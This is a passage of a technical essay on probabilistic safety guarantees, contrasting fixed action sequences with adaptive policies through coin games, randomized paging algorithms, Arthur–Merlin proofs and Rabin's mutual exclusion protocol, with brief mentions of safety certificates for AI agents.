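# Guarantees for Every Fixed Action Sequence and Agents That Adapt to Observed Randomness

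## Three meanings of "safe for every action sequence"

A probabilistic safety guarantee puts an upper bound on the probability that something goes wrong. Computer scientists prove such bounds for randomized algorithms, statisticians for estimates from random samples, and control engineers for machines that act in noisy surroundings. In each field, the probability is over some source of randomness, and the bound must hold whatever a user, an opponent or an agent does. The guarantee often has the form "for every sequence of actions, the probability of harm is at most δ."

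"Safe for every action sequence" is ambiguous. It can describe an agent that fixes all its actions beforehand or one that chooses each action after observing the random outcomes so far. A harm with a chance of one in a thousand, or even less, under every fixed sequence can become certain when the agent observes outcomes before acting. Formally, the two readings differ in whether "for every sequence" stands outside or inside the probability, and ordinary prose often leaves this unclear.

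### Sequences, policies and adversaries

An agent acts for T rounds and picks one action per round from a finite set A. An *action sequence* a = (a₁, …, a_T) is a list of actions the agent fixes before it sees any random outcome. There are |A|^T such sequences, where |A| is the number of actions in A. The *history* at round t is everything the agent has observed before choosing that round's action, and a *policy* π is a rule that chooses each action based on the history.

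We can imagine that all the random draws happen at the start and are sealed in envelopes, some of which the agent opens as it acts. This doesn't change the probabilities, just as a coin tossed at dawn and covered until noon has the same odds as one tossed at noon. If the probabilities depend on the action, each possible action has its own envelope. For a fixed action sequence a, bad(a) is the event that a leads to harm under the draws in the envelopes. A policy π can produce different sequences under different draws, so bad(π) is the event that the sequence π produces under the actual draws leads to harm.

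The names for the two kinds of chooser come from research on online algorithms, which must answer each request without knowing the later ones. Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, define an *oblivious adversary* as one who knows the algorithm but must construct all the requests before any moves take place. An *adaptive adversary* makes each request depend on the algorithm's earlier answers, and so on its earlier random draws. (They also sort adaptive adversaries by how they serve their own requests.) In their notation, an adaptive adversary is a list of functions, one per round, that each take the answers so far and return the next request, so it is a policy in the sense above. The adversary represents the worst case and need not be hostile. Albers (2003), in *Online algorithms*, says the "crucial question" is whether the adversary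 may see the outcomes of the algorithm's earlier random choices.

An agent may also toss coins of its own. Ben-David and colleagues treat a randomized algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic ones, and a randomized agent can be treated the same way. If the agent's private coins are independent of the envelopes, its chance of causing harm is an average over deterministic policies and cannot exceed the chance under the worst of them, so it is enough to consider deterministic policies from here on.

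### The three readings

The sentence "every action sequence is safe with probability at least 1 − δ" can now mean any of these:

- Fixed-sequence guarantee: for all a, P(bad(a)) ≤ δ.
- Policy guarantee: for all π, P(bad(π)) ≤ δ.
- Simultaneous guarantee: P(there is an a with bad(a)) ≤ δ.

A fixed-sequence guarantee applies to each action sequence separately, and different sequences may fail under different random draws. Under a simultaneous guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, the random draws will be such that no action sequence causes harm.

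The simultaneous guarantee implies the policy guarantee. Whenever a policy π causes harm, the sequence a that it played satisfies bad(a). So bad(π) is at most as probable as the event that bad(a) holds for some a. The policy guarantee implies the fixed-sequence guarantee, because a fixed sequence is a policy that ignores the history. Neither converse holds in general.

Signal processing has names for the two ends of this scale. In sparse recovery, an engineer measures a long signal with a random matrix that has far fewer rows than the signal has entries, then reconstructs the signal's few large entries. In *Sublinear Time, Measurement-Optimal, Sparse Recovery For All*, Porat and Strauss (2010) distinguish a "foreach" model, in which a random matrix probably works for each given signal, from a "forall" model, in which one matrix works for all signals at once. They say in a footnote that the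 two models differ in the order of the quantifiers. They also explain that the foreach model can fail if someone sees how the engineer reacts to the first reconstructed signal, because that person may learn enough about the matrix to build a second signal that the matrix cannot detect.

### Ten coins

All three readings differ in the following game. In each of ten rounds, someone tosses a fair coin with outcome c_t equal to 0 or 1, and the agent names a bit a_t. Harm occurs if a_t = c_t in all ten rounds.

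Any list written beforehand matches exactly one of the 2¹⁰ = 1024 equally likely outcomes, so its failure probability is 1/1024. Now suppose the agent sees each coin only after naming its bit for that round. The history then contains only earlier coins, which are independent of the current one. Whatever the history and whatever bit the agent names, the bit matches with probability 1/2, so the probability of matching all ten coins is again 1/1024. If the agent sees each coin before naming its bit, it copies the coin and always causes harm. In both versions of the game, a matching sequence always exists, namely c itself, but an agent that sees each coin only after naming its bit has no way to know that sequence in time.

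| | Agent sees each coin after acting | Agent sees each coin before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Any fixed sequence: P(bad(a)) | 1/1024 | 1/1024 |
| Worst policy: P(bad(π)) | 1/1024 | 1 |
| P(there is an a with bad(a)) | 1 | 1 |

Both columns use the same coins and the same rule for harm. They differ only in when the agent sees the draw. In intermediate cases, an agent that sees the draw before acting in k of the ten rounds matches all ten coins with probability 2^−(10−k), which is 1/32 for k = 5.

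*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a single coin. If a program tosses a coin and then an adaptive adversary picks a bit, the adversary can always make the bit match the coin. If the adversary picks before the toss, they match with probability 1/2. The two programs are equivalent for an oblivious adversary. The paper also describes a toy memory cache with the same structure as the ten-coin game. The cache holds one of two pages, a request for the other page counts as a miss, and after every miss a fair coin decides which page the cache holds next. An oblivious adversary gets n misses in n requests with probability 1/2ⁿ, while an adaptive adversary can do so with probability 1.

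An agent that sees each round's outcome only after acting in that round can still do harm if the same random draw affects later rounds. Some definitions restrict the agent only in this way. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) lets an adaptive adversary use the results of randomization on earlier time steps but not on the current one. That restriction does protect in the ten-coin game, because every round brings *fresh randomness*, a new coin independent of everything already revealed. It may not protect when there is *persistent randomness*, which is drawn once and used again later. Suppose a vault's code is a random number from 0 to 9999. The agent has 14 guesses, and after each wrong one a display shows whether the code is higher or lower. A fixed list of 14 guesses opens the vault with probability at most 14/10,000, or 0.14 percent. An agent that halves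 the remaining range with each guess always opens it, since 14 halvings can handle more than 16,000 codes. The agent sees each display only after guessing, but it can use what it learns about the code in later guesses. The toy cache also has persistent randomness, because the coin tossed after one miss decides whether the next request misses.

A list of actions written in advance counts as an action sequence, in the sense of the fixed-sequence guarantee, only if its t-th entry belongs to round t no matter how the draws come out. Chen and colleagues also describe how a list without this property can make actions depend on the draws. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin x. If x is 0, it asks the adversary for a bit y, and then in either case it asks for a bit z. The adversary has written the list "1, 0" in advance, and the program takes entries from it as needed. If x is 1, the program makes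 only one request and z becomes 1. If x is 0, the first request uses up the 1 and z becomes 0. So z always equals x, although the adversary fixed its list before the toss and never saw the result, because the number of entries the program uses depends on x. A script that an agent works through at a pace set by random events therefore behaves like a policy, even if it was written in advance.

### When the readings agree

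A deterministic system has no randomness for an agent to react to. Each event bad(a) has probability 0 or 1, so a fixed-sequence guarantee with any δ below 1 already rules out harm under every sequence at once. Similarly, Ben-David and colleagues note that an adaptive adversary has no advantage over an oblivious one against a deterministic online algorithm, because the oblivious adversary can predict the algorithm's answers.

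Guarantees in the form of a logical invariant belong here. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) contains a safety theorem about any finite execution trace that an adversarial language-model policy generates. The proof is by induction on the length of the trace. The initial state satisfies a safety formula, and a solver checks each further operation that the agent proposes. The theorem holds for each trace and involves no probability, so it doesn't matter that the model samples its outputs at random. The theorem does assume that the translation from natural language into the solver's formal terms is faithful. If the translation had a small probability of error, the claim would again include a failure probability δ, and we would again have to ask which reading it has.

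The readings also agree when δ = 0 and there are only countably many sequences, because each bad(a) then has probability zero, and so does the union of countably many such events. They can differ when there are uncountably many sequences. Suppose a single draw is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the agent names a real number. Every number fixed in advance matches the draw with probability zero, but an agent that has seen the draw can repeat it. The same problem arises in endless games with only two actions, because there are uncountably many infinite sequences of bits. If infinitely many coins replace the ten, each fixed sequence succeeds with probability 0, while the copying agent still succeeds with probability 1. The readings agree again if harm is always evident after finitely many rounds, since there are only countably many finite lists of actions.

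A third case concerns only the fixed-sequence and policy guarantees. Suppose that everything the agent ever observes is independent of the draws that decide the harm. Then so is the sequence it ends up playing, and

P(bad(π)) = Σ_a P(π plays a) · P(bad(a)) ≤ δ.

Such an agent may react in any way to the weather, the clock or the wording of a task. But the independence must hold for all the observations taken together, not just for each one separately. Suppose a coin c decides the harm, and the agent first sees an unrelated random bit r, then later sees whether r equals c. Each observation on its own is a fair coin toss whatever c is, but the two together reveal c.

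At the opposite extreme, an agent that opens every envelope before its first action can play a harmful sequence whenever one exists, so for that agent the policy guarantee and the simultaneous guarantee are equivalent.

### Counting sequences

How can one get from a fixed-sequence guarantee to something stronger? The most general way is the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of any of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. Applied to the events bad(a), it gives

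P(there is an a with bad(a)) ≤ Σ_a P(bad(a)) ≤ |A|^T · δ.

This is a simultaneous guarantee and hence also a policy guarantee, regardless of what the agent sees or when. It needs no assumption about how the draws depend on one another, but the bound multiplies δ by |A|^T. With two actions and δ = 10⁻⁶, ten rounds give 1024 sequences and a bound of about 0.001, which is still useful. Twenty rounds give 1,048,576 sequences and a bound slightly above 1, which rules out nothing.

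The union bound can sum over action sequences instead of policies. An agent that sees each of the ten coins before acting can face 2 + 4 + … + 1024 = 2046 different runs of observed coins. It can answer each with either bit, so it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies. Whatever the tosses, each policy plays one of the 1024 sequences, so 1024 terms cover every policy. In the ten-coin game, the sum is 1024 · 1/1024 = 1, which is exactly the probability that a matching sequence exists, because no two sequences match under the same tosses. When the same draws make many sequences fail together, the union bound overstates the probability that some sequence fails, sometimes by a lot.

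The sum also includes fewer sequences if the agent learns only a little. An agent that knows only an s-bit message about the draws can play at most 2^s different sequences, one per message, so its failure probability is at most 2^s · δ. In the ten-coin game, three peeks give three bits, and the bound of 8 · 1/1024 = 1/128 is the peeking agent's actual failure probability. Gilbert, Hemenway and colleagues prove a similar lemma for adversaries with limited information in *Recovering Simple Signals*. Their example is a ship whose radar uses a random measurement matrix. When the radar detects a missile, the ship takes evasive action, and the attacker watches the manoeuvre and adjusts the second missile. Engineers often build such a matrix into the hardware, so the ship cannot draw a new one between attacks, and a guarantee for each signal fixed in advance no longer covers the second missile.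 But the manoeuvre reveals only a few bits about the matrix, so a modest reduction in δ can offset what the attacker learns.

The resources needed for such a reduction depend on the system, and for sparse recovery they are known. *L2/L2-foreach sparse recovery with low risk* (Gilbert, Ngo and colleagues, 2013) varies the failure probability p to move between the foreach and forall models. For a signal of N entries with k large ones, and with Euclidean error, the necessary number of measurements grows like k·log(N/k) + log(1/p). Halving the failure probability therefore adds a constant number of measurements, and protecting against an adversary who learns s bits adds about s, because p must shrink by a factor of 2^s. At p = 0, the forall model, the necessary number is proportional to N, which defeats the purpose of taking far fewer measurements than the signal has entries. A simultaneous guarantee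 can therefore be impractical in a system where protection against a partly informed adversary requires few extra measurements.

### Bounds that hold given every history

Another way to a policy guarantee avoids counting sequences altogether. It asks for a stronger fact about each single step.

Suppose that in each round t, the probability of harm is at most δ_t given any history that can arise at that round, whatever action the agent takes. Then every policy has failure probability at most δ₁ + … + δ_T.

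To prove it, fix a policy π and let F_t be the event that harm occurs for the first time in round t. Once the history is h, the policy's action is settled, and the assumption gives P(F_t | h) ≤ δ_t. Averaging over histories,

P(F_t) = Σ_h P(h) · P(F_t | h) ≤ δ_t · Σ_h P(h) ≤ δ_t.

Harm under π means that one of F₁, …, F_T happens, so its probability is at most the sum of the δ_t.

The bound does not depend on the number of actions. If each δ_t is 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.00002 for twenty rounds and 0.001 for a thousand, whether the agent has two actions or two billion. But it requires each action's failure probability to be at most δ_t given every history h. When each round uses fresh randomness, a bound that holds for each action also holds given every history, because the new draw is independent of what the agent has seen. With persistent randomness, this can fail badly. In the vault game,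 a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/10,000, but after enough answers of "higher" and "lower" only one code remains, and given that history the next guess succeeds with probability 1.

Even with fresh randomness, the sum can greatly overestimate the probability of harm. In the ten-coin game, harm can occur only in the last round. If the first nine coins have all matched, the probability of harm in that round is 1/2, so the lemma gives a bound of 1/2, while the true probability is 1/1024. Conditioning on every history as before and multiplying the ten chances of a match gives the exact figure. The lemma works best when each round carries its own small risk, and worst when danger builds up slowly and the agent can see it building.

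Current work on AI agents relies on guarantees of this type. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) aims for a thin filter around a language-model agent that keeps the probability of an unsafe outcome within a bounded task below a chosen ceiling. The filter would be certified once for every controller that respects it. This policy guarantee is useful because developers replace the model within months, and an argument about one model goes out of date with it. The paper models the agent's interaction with its software as a finite controlled Markov chain, a system in which the odds for the next state depend only on the present state and action. In such a chain, a bound that holds for each state and action also holds given any history. How well the guarantee carries over to a real agent therefore depends on whether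 the few facts recorded in the state capture everything in the past that affects the odds.

### Merlin, Arthur and the order of moves

Complexity theory has a clear example in which the union bound is small enough to be useful. Babai and Moran (1988) describe games between King Arthur, who can toss coins and compute for a limited time, and the wizard Merlin, who has unlimited computing power. Merlin wants to convince Arthur, who does not trust him, that a string x is in a set L. In a Merlin–Arthur (MA) proof, Merlin first sends a purported proof w, and Arthur then tosses coins r and runs a check V(x, w, r). In an Arthur–Merlin (AM) proof, Arthur first tosses the coins and shows them to Merlin, who then sends w.

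Soundness is the requirement that Arthur seldom accepts a false claim. If x does not belong to L, then with an error bound of 1/2 the two conditions are:

- MA: for all w, P_r(V(x, w, r) accepts) ≤ 1/2.
- AM: P_r(there is a w for which V(x, w, r) accepts) ≤ 1/2.

If we treat w as the action sequence, MA has a fixed-sequence guarantee and AM has a simultaneous one. In AM, Merlin sees all the coins before his only move, so the simultaneous guarantee is also the policy guarantee for Merlin.

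Now take proofs of 100 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and an error of 1/2 for each says nothing about whether some proof would fool Arthur on a given set of coins. Arthur can, however, run the check 200 times on the same w with independent coins and accept only if every run accepts. *Another proof that BPP ⊆ PH (and more)* defines MA so that a correct proof of a true claim passes under all possible coins, and under that definition the repetition never hurts an honest Merlin. For each false proof the error falls to 2⁻²⁰⁰. The union bound then gives

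P(some 100-bit proof passes all 200 checks) ≤ 2¹⁰⁰ · 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Arthur can publish all 200 sets of coins in advance and let Merlin study them for as long as he likes, which turns the MA proof into an AM proof.

Definitions of MA vary in their constants. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002), Arthur accepts true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. The post adds that the 2/3 can be raised to 1 and the 1/3 made exponentially small. Beame and Phelps-Goodman (2004), in *Arthur-Merlin Games*, do not require Arthur to accept true claims with certainty. They first bound how much Merlin can gain by moving second. For each set of coin flips, the best proof's chance of success is at most the sum of all the proofs' chances. Averaged over the coin flips, that sum is at most the number of proofs times the success chance of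 the best proof fixed in advance. Arthur then decides by majority over repeated checks. With a starting error of 1/8 and 100-bit proofs, their formula gives 204 repetitions, which leaves an error of at most 1/4 even though Merlin sees all the coin flips.

Repetition works because it adds coins without giving Merlin more choices. He must give the same 100-bit answer to all 200 checks, so the number of possible answers stays at 2¹⁰⁰ while the error for each keeps falling. An agent that acts over many rounds rarely faces this restriction. If the ten-coin game is extended to T rounds, the chance for each fixed sequence drops to 2^−T, but the number of sequences rises to 2^T, so the product stays at 1. The calculation above would fail in the same way if Merlin could give a separate answer to each check, because he would have 200 chances to react to the coins.

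Longer games between Arthur and Merlin need both tools, and Babai and Moran combine them to shorten a game of t moves to roughly half its length. They cut the game into segments and let Arthur reveal some random moves early. To limit what Merlin gains from this, the two play each segment on m boards in parallel. Arthur makes separate random moves on each board, while Merlin must make the same move on all of them. For any fixed move by Merlin, the probability that his odds improve greatly on a substantial fraction of the boards is below 2^−m/(2t), and a union bound over his possible moves covers the best one. Keeping all the boards would make the game grow exponentially, so Arthur picks one at random and play continues only on that board. Across segments, Babai and Moran bound the chance that Merlin's prospects jump at each step, given no earlier jump, and add up these conditional probabilities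 over the whole game instead of counting Merlin's strategies. The total is little more than 1/4, small enough for Arthur to keep rejecting false claims.

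## Caching against three kinds of adversary

A computer keeps a small part of its data in fast memory and must keep choosing which part. Algorithms that choose randomly can do well against every list of requests fixed in advance but much worse against a requester who watches them. Computer scientists know exactly how much worse for this problem. Their guarantees concern the expected number of cache misses instead of failure probabilities, but the gap between fixed sequences and policies is the same.

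### Paging and the competitive ratio

In the *paging problem*, the fast memory, or cache, has K slots that each hold one page of data. Requests for pages arrive one at a time. A request is a hit if the page is in the cache. Otherwise it is a miss, and the algorithm must load the page and evict another to make room. The algorithm's cost is its number of misses. An offline algorithm, unlike an online one, knows the whole list of requests in advance. Albers reports Belady's proof that an offline algorithm has the fewest misses if it always evicts the page whose next request is furthest away.

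The number of misses alone is a poor measure, since a list that never repeats a page makes every algorithm miss every time. Sleator and Tarjan therefore proposed comparing an online algorithm with the best offline one. An algorithm is c-competitive if there is a constant b such that, for every request sequence,

E[misses of the algorithm] ≤ c · (fewest possible misses) + b.

The expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices, and b covers start-up overhead that doesn't grow with the length of the list. The smallest such c is the algorithm's *competitive ratio*.

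No deterministic algorithm has a ratio below K, even if there are only K + 1 pages in all. Exactly one page is then missing from the cache at any moment, and an adversary who can predict the algorithm always requests that page, so the algorithm misses every time. The offline optimum misses at most once in K requests, because it evicts the page that will be requested last, after the K − 1 pages it keeps. Sleator and Tarjan also showed that LRU, which evicts the page that has gone longest without a request, achieves the ratio K.

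### The marking algorithm, phase by phase

*Competitive Paging Algorithms* (Fiat et al., 1991) presents a randomized marking algorithm that does far better against fixed lists. The algorithm marks each page when it is requested. On a miss, it evicts a page chosen uniformly at random from the unmarked pages in the cache. If all K cached pages are marked when a miss occurs, it first erases the marks and starts a new phase.

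In an example with K = 4 and five pages, A to E, the cache holds A, B, C and D, all marked. A request for E misses and starts a phase, so the algorithm clears the marks and evicts one of the four old pages at random. The next requests in the list are for A, B and C.

- A is missing with probability 1/4. If it is, the algorithm brings it back and evicts B, C or D at random. If it isn't, the missing page is already equally likely to be B, C or D.
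- B is therefore missing with probability 1/3, and by the same reasoning C is missing with probability 1/2.
- E, A, B and C now have marks and fill the cache. D is certainly missing, and the next request for it starts a new phase.

Further requests for marked pages are always hits. The expected number of misses in the phase is 1 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2, or about 2.08, regardless of the order of the requests. For general K, the sum is the K-th harmonic number, H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which grows roughly like the natural logarithm of K.

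The best offline algorithm also misses at least once per phase. Just after the first request of a phase, its cache holds that page and K − 1 others, and the adversary requests all K other pages by the time the next phase starts. So an oblivious adversary can force a ratio of at most H_K. For K = 100, H_K is about 5.2, compared with 100 for any deterministic algorithm.

With more than K + 1 pages, a phase can include several pages that did not occur in the phase before. If there are ℓ of these, each causes one miss, and the phase's other pages are missing from the cache with probabilities of at most ℓ/K, ℓ/(K − 1) and so on down to ℓ/(ℓ + 1), so the expected number of misses is at most ℓ · H_K. This phase and the one before it contain K + ℓ different pages, so any algorithm misses at least ℓ times across the two, or ℓ/2 times per phase on average. The marking algorithm's ratio is therefore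 at most 2H_K, and Albers notes that more complicated algorithms achieve H_K.

No algorithm can do better than H_K against an oblivious adversary. Pollett (2015) sketches a proof with K + 1 pages, in which each request is drawn at random from the K pages other than the one just requested. Any online algorithm leaves one of those K pages out of its cache, so it misses with probability 1/K each time. After a miss, the offline optimum evicts the page that will come up last and doesn't miss again until all K other pages have appeared. When j of them have yet to appear, the wait for the next one averages K/j requests, so the time between the optimum's misses averages K/K + K/(K − 1) + … + K/1 = K · H_K requests. In that time the online algorithm misses H_K times on average and the optimum once. For any given algorithm, some fixed list of requests must be at least as bad as the random lists are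 on average, and the adversary can use that list.

After the request for E, an adversary that can see the cache requests whichever of A, B, C and D the algorithm evicted. The algorithm then evicts another unmarked page, and the adversary requests that one. Every request is a miss, so the phase has K misses instead of H_K. The proof for fixed lists relied on the missing page being equally likely to be any of the unmarked pages, which is true given the requests so far but false given the contents of the cache. The eviction coin is persistent randomness because its result determines which page is missing until the next miss.

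The attack requires knowing which page was evicted. Suppose the adversary learns only whether each request was a hit or a miss, as a program might by timing its own memory accesses. With K + 1 pages, this information doesn't help against the marking algorithm. After the request for A, the missing page is equally likely to be B, C or D whether the request hit or missed, so the probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 hold given any history of hits and misses.

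### What the adversary sees and what it pays

Against an adaptive adversary, the right-hand side of the competitive ratio also needs a new definition. The requests now depend on the algorithm's coins, so the adversary's own cost of serving them is random too, and it depends on when the adversary has to make its own evictions. The oblivious adversary still pays the optimal offline cost of its list, but Ben-David and colleagues divide adaptive adversaries into two kinds:

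- The *adaptive online adversary* serves each of its requests at once, before the algorithm does.
- The *adaptive offline adversary* serves its requests optimally at the end, when it knows the whole sequence.

The three therefore differ in what the adversary sees and whether it must serve its requests as they come. The timing of service matters only for an adaptive adversary, which doesn't know its future requests because they depend on coins that the algorithm has yet to toss. An oblivious adversary wrote the whole list in advance, so it would gain nothing by waiting. For either adaptive adversary, an algorithm is c-competitive if its expected cost is at most c times the adversary's expected cost, plus a constant.

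Ben-David and colleagues construct a simple game that separates the two effects. The game has very many elements, arranged in pairs of mates. The algorithm and the adversary each name an element, and the adversary announces a target. A player receives a penalty of 1 for having named the target, 100 for having named its mate and 10 for having named anything else. These penalties are one instance of their construction. Suppose the algorithm names an element at random.

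An oblivious adversary fixes a target in advance and names it, so its loss is 1 while the algorithm's is almost always 10. An adaptive online adversary must name its own element before it sees the algorithm's. It can then announce the mate of the algorithm's element as the target, which gives the algorithm a loss of 100, but its own element is almost certainly unrelated to the target and gives it a loss of 10. The ratio is again about 10. An adaptive offline adversary names its own element after announcing the same target, so its loss is 1 while the algorithm's is 100.

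### No algorithm does better than K against an adaptive online adversary

Albers credits Raghavan and Snir with the result that no randomized algorithm can have a ratio below K against adaptive online adversaries. A short argument confirms this for paging. If there are K + 1 pages and the adversary always requests the one missing from the algorithm's cache, the algorithm misses on all T requests. We still need to show that the adversary can serve the same requests with about T/K misses, without knowing what it will request next.

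Suppose the adversary runs K caches side by side, each missing a different page, so that every page except the one just requested is missing from exactly one cache. The next request is for a different page, since the algorithm still holds the one it just loaded. The one cache that lacks the new page loads it and evicts the page requested just before. Each cache again lacks a different page, and all of them hold the latest request, so the step can repeat.

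Each request thus causes a miss in exactly one of the K caches, so they have T misses in total and T/K on average. At least one cache has an expected number of misses no higher than this average, and the adversary uses that cache to serve its requests. Its evictions depend only on past requests, as the definition requires. The algorithm's expected number of misses is therefore at least K times the adversary's, however the algorithm uses its coins.

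### The RANDOM algorithm with 100 slots

RANDOM is the simplest randomized paging algorithm. On each miss it evicts a page chosen uniformly from all K pages in the cache, and it keeps no marks or other records. With K = 100, its competitive ratio is 100 against oblivious and adaptive online adversaries and about 519 against adaptive offline ones.

RANDOM's ratio against an oblivious adversary is easy to mistake for H_K, because Ben-David and colleagues quote H_K in the same passage in which they discuss RANDOM. H_K is the best ratio that any paging algorithm can achieve against an oblivious adversary, and RANDOM doesn't achieve it. Law (1999), in *A New Competitive Analysis of Randomized Caching*, cites a proof by Raghavan and Snir that no memoryless algorithm has a ratio below K. To see why, suppose the list requests the same 100 pages over and over, and the cache holds 99 of them and one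 useless page. On each miss, RANDOM evicts the useless page with probability 1/100. Until then, it keeps evicting pages that the list will soon request again, so it misses 100 times on average, while the optimum misses once. The adversary then makes another page useless and starts again, without needing to look at the cache.

Such lists are unusual because the optimum hardly ever misses on them. Law shows that RANDOM's ratio is at most 7.04, for any cache size, on fixed lists where the optimum hits 90 percent of the time. The ratio of 100 is a worst case over all lists, and typical hardware caches may have a much lower ratio.

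The ratio is still at most K against an adaptive online adversary. Ramanarayana (2011) proves this in *Randomization in Online algorithms* using an account that holds K credits for every page in RANDOM's cache that the adversary's cache lacks. If a request is a hit for the adversary and a miss for RANDOM, then RANDOM's cache contains at least one such page, and RANDOM evicts one with probability at least 1/K. This frees at least 1 credit on average, which covers the miss. If both miss, RANDOM's miss plus the expected rise in the required balance is at most K, which is the amount allowed for each adversary miss. Summed over all requests, RANDOM's expected number of misses is at most K times the adversary's, plus a constant.

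The bound also holds for many problems in which some moves cost more than others. In *Random Walks on Weighted Graphs, and Applications to On-line Algorithms*, Coppersmith, Doyle and colleagues (1990) take the eviction probabilities from a network of resistors that matches the costs. When all costs are equal, the probabilities are equal too, and the method reduces to RANDOM.

The credit argument works only if the adversary's cache is fixed before RANDOM tosses its coin, which isn't true of an adaptive offline adversary. Suppose there are 101 pages and the adversary always requests the one missing from RANDOM's cache. RANDOM misses every time, and the next missing page is equally likely to be any of the 100 pages other than the one just requested. RANDOM's coin tosses therefore generate exactly the random list from Pollett's proof. An adversary that serves this list afterwards misses only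 once per round, and a round lasts K · H_K requests on average, or about 519. An adaptive online adversary has to guess which page will be requested last. Whatever page it leaves out of its cache, RANDOM evicts that page next with probability 1/100, so the adversary misses about once in 100 requests.

### Two theorems about the adaptive offline adversary

Ben-David and colleagues prove that randomization gives no advantage against the adaptive offline adversary. If some randomized algorithm is c-competitive against every such adversary, then a c-competitive deterministic algorithm exists (Theorem 2.1). The theorem covers any problem in which each request has finitely many possible answers, as in paging, where the answer is the slot to overwrite.

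The proof treats the problem as a game between a requester and an answerer. A position consists of the requests and answers so far. The requester has won once the answerer's cost exceeds c times the optimal cost for those requests plus the constant. A position is winning for the requester if the requester can force a win from it within some fixed number of moves, however the answerer plays.

1. Suppose the requester could win from the start. The winning strategy would be an adaptive offline adversary that pushes every deterministic algorithm over the bound.
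2. A randomized algorithm's expected cost is an average over deterministic ones, so it would also exceed the bound, which contradicts the assumption. So the starting position is not winning for the requester.
3. From any position that is not winning, every request has an answer that leads to another such position. Otherwise some request would lead to a win after each of the finitely many answers. The longest of those wins, plus one move, would give a fixed limit, and the original position would have been winning after all.
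4. The answerer always gives such an answer. This is a deterministic algorithm, and its cost never exceeds the bound.

The first step requires one strategy that defeats every deterministic algorithm. An adaptive adversary can do this because it adjusts its requests to the algorithm's answers. An oblivious adversary may need a different list of requests for each algorithm, and a list that works badly for one may be harmless to most of the others. A randomized algorithm can exploit this, as the marking algorithm does.

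The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the deterministic algorithm, and sometimes no computer program can carry it out. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game by Deng and Mahajan that has a computable randomized strategy with ratio 1 but no computable deterministic algorithm with a finite ratio.

By Theorem 2.2, if an algorithm G is c-competitive against adaptive online adversaries and some algorithm H is d-competitive against oblivious ones, then G is c·d-competitive against adaptive offline adversaries. The proof turns any adaptive offline adversary into an adaptive online one by keeping its requests but serving them as they arrive, using H with private coins. G's cost is therefore at most c times H's. The requests depend on G's coins but not on H's, so H can treat them as fixed in advance, and its cost is at most d times the optimum.

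For RANDOM, the theorem gives 100 · 5.2 (about 519 using the unrounded factor), which matches the attack above exactly. In the game of mates, it gives 10 · 10 = 100. Together, the two theorems imply that if a randomized algorithm has a ratio of c against adaptive online adversaries, then there is a deterministic algorithm with a ratio of at most c².

The product is only an upper bound, and the marking algorithm stays well below it. It never misses more than K times in a phase, however its coins fall, so its ratio cannot exceed K against any adversary. For 100 slots and 101 pages, the ratios are:

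| Algorithm | Oblivious | Adaptive online | Adaptive offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRU (deterministic) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Marking | 5.2 | 100 | 100 |
| RANDOM | 100 | 100 | 519 |

A published competitive ratio therefore means little without a named adversary. The three algorithms look equally good if we compare only their ratios against adaptive online adversaries, but marking looks about nineteen times better than the other two if we compare their ratios against oblivious ones.

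The increases between columns have different causes. Marking goes from 5.2 to 100 because the adversary has seen the cache's contents and can make it miss more often. When RANDOM goes from 100 to 519, its behavior need not change, since both adaptive adversaries can send the same requests and RANDOM misses every one. The figure rises because those misses are compared with a smaller number of misses. The choice of what to compare against also underlies the dispute over policy regret in repeated prediction.

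## Concurrent programs and schedulers that see the coin flips

When several processes run at once, a *scheduler* decides which of them takes the next step. Its choices may depend on what the processes have done so far, so proofs about randomized concurrent programs treat it as an adaptive adversary. In 1982, Michael Rabin published a randomized concurrent program with a fairness guarantee for every schedule. The guarantee is false, and the proof fails because Rabin considered only the odds of the random draws and not how a scheduler could react to them.

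### Rabin's lottery

Rabin's algorithm solves the problem of *mutual exclusion*, in which up to n processes compete for a resource that only one of them may use at a time. A process that holds the resource is in its *critical section*. The processes coordinate through one shared variable, which each can read and change in a single step. *Randomness versus Non-Determinism in Distributed Computing* (Saias, 1995) explains that randomness can reduce the number of values this variable needs. Burns and colleagues had proved that a deterministic algorithm needs at least n values to keep the resource in use and limit how often others can overtake a waiting process. Rabin's algorithm needs a number of values proportional to log n, which comes to 5,000 for about a million processes (2²⁰).

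The shared variable stores whether the critical section is free, the highest lottery number in the current round, and a round number drawn at random from 100 values. A round lasts from one entry into the critical section to the next. Each process also stores its own lottery number and the round number it last read.

1. At each step, a competing process first checks whether it can enter. The critical section must be free, its round number must match the shared one, and its lottery number must equal the record.
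2. If it can't enter, it checks whether its lottery number is left over from an earlier round. It assumes so if its round number is out of date or its lottery number exceeds the record. It then draws a new number, which is ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ up to a cap of log₂ n + 4, and updates the record and its own round number.
3. A process that enters resets the record to 0 and draws a new round number for everyone.

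Rabin claimed that if m processes compete in a round, each wins with probability at least about 2/(3m). The arithmetic is correct. When m processes draw numbers independently, exactly one holds the highest number with probability at least about 2/3, and by symmetry each process is equally likely to be that one. With two processes, for instance, the probability of a tie is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

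The scheduler in Rabin's setting sees only which process took each step and whether that process is idle, trying to enter its critical section, inside it or leaving it, so it can't read the lottery numbers. Rabin nevertheless described the protocol as "sufficiently robust to have the desired property of fairness for every schedule".

### A set of competitors that depends on the draws

Lynch and Saias (1991), in *An Analysis of Rabin's Randomized Mutual Exclusion Algorithm*, showed that the claim is false, as is a much weaker one with n in place of m. Saias's thesis gives a schedule that defeats the original claim. The scheduler lets process 1 take a step while another process is still in the critical section. Once the section is free, it gives processes 2 through n two consecutive steps each, in order, before returning to process 1.

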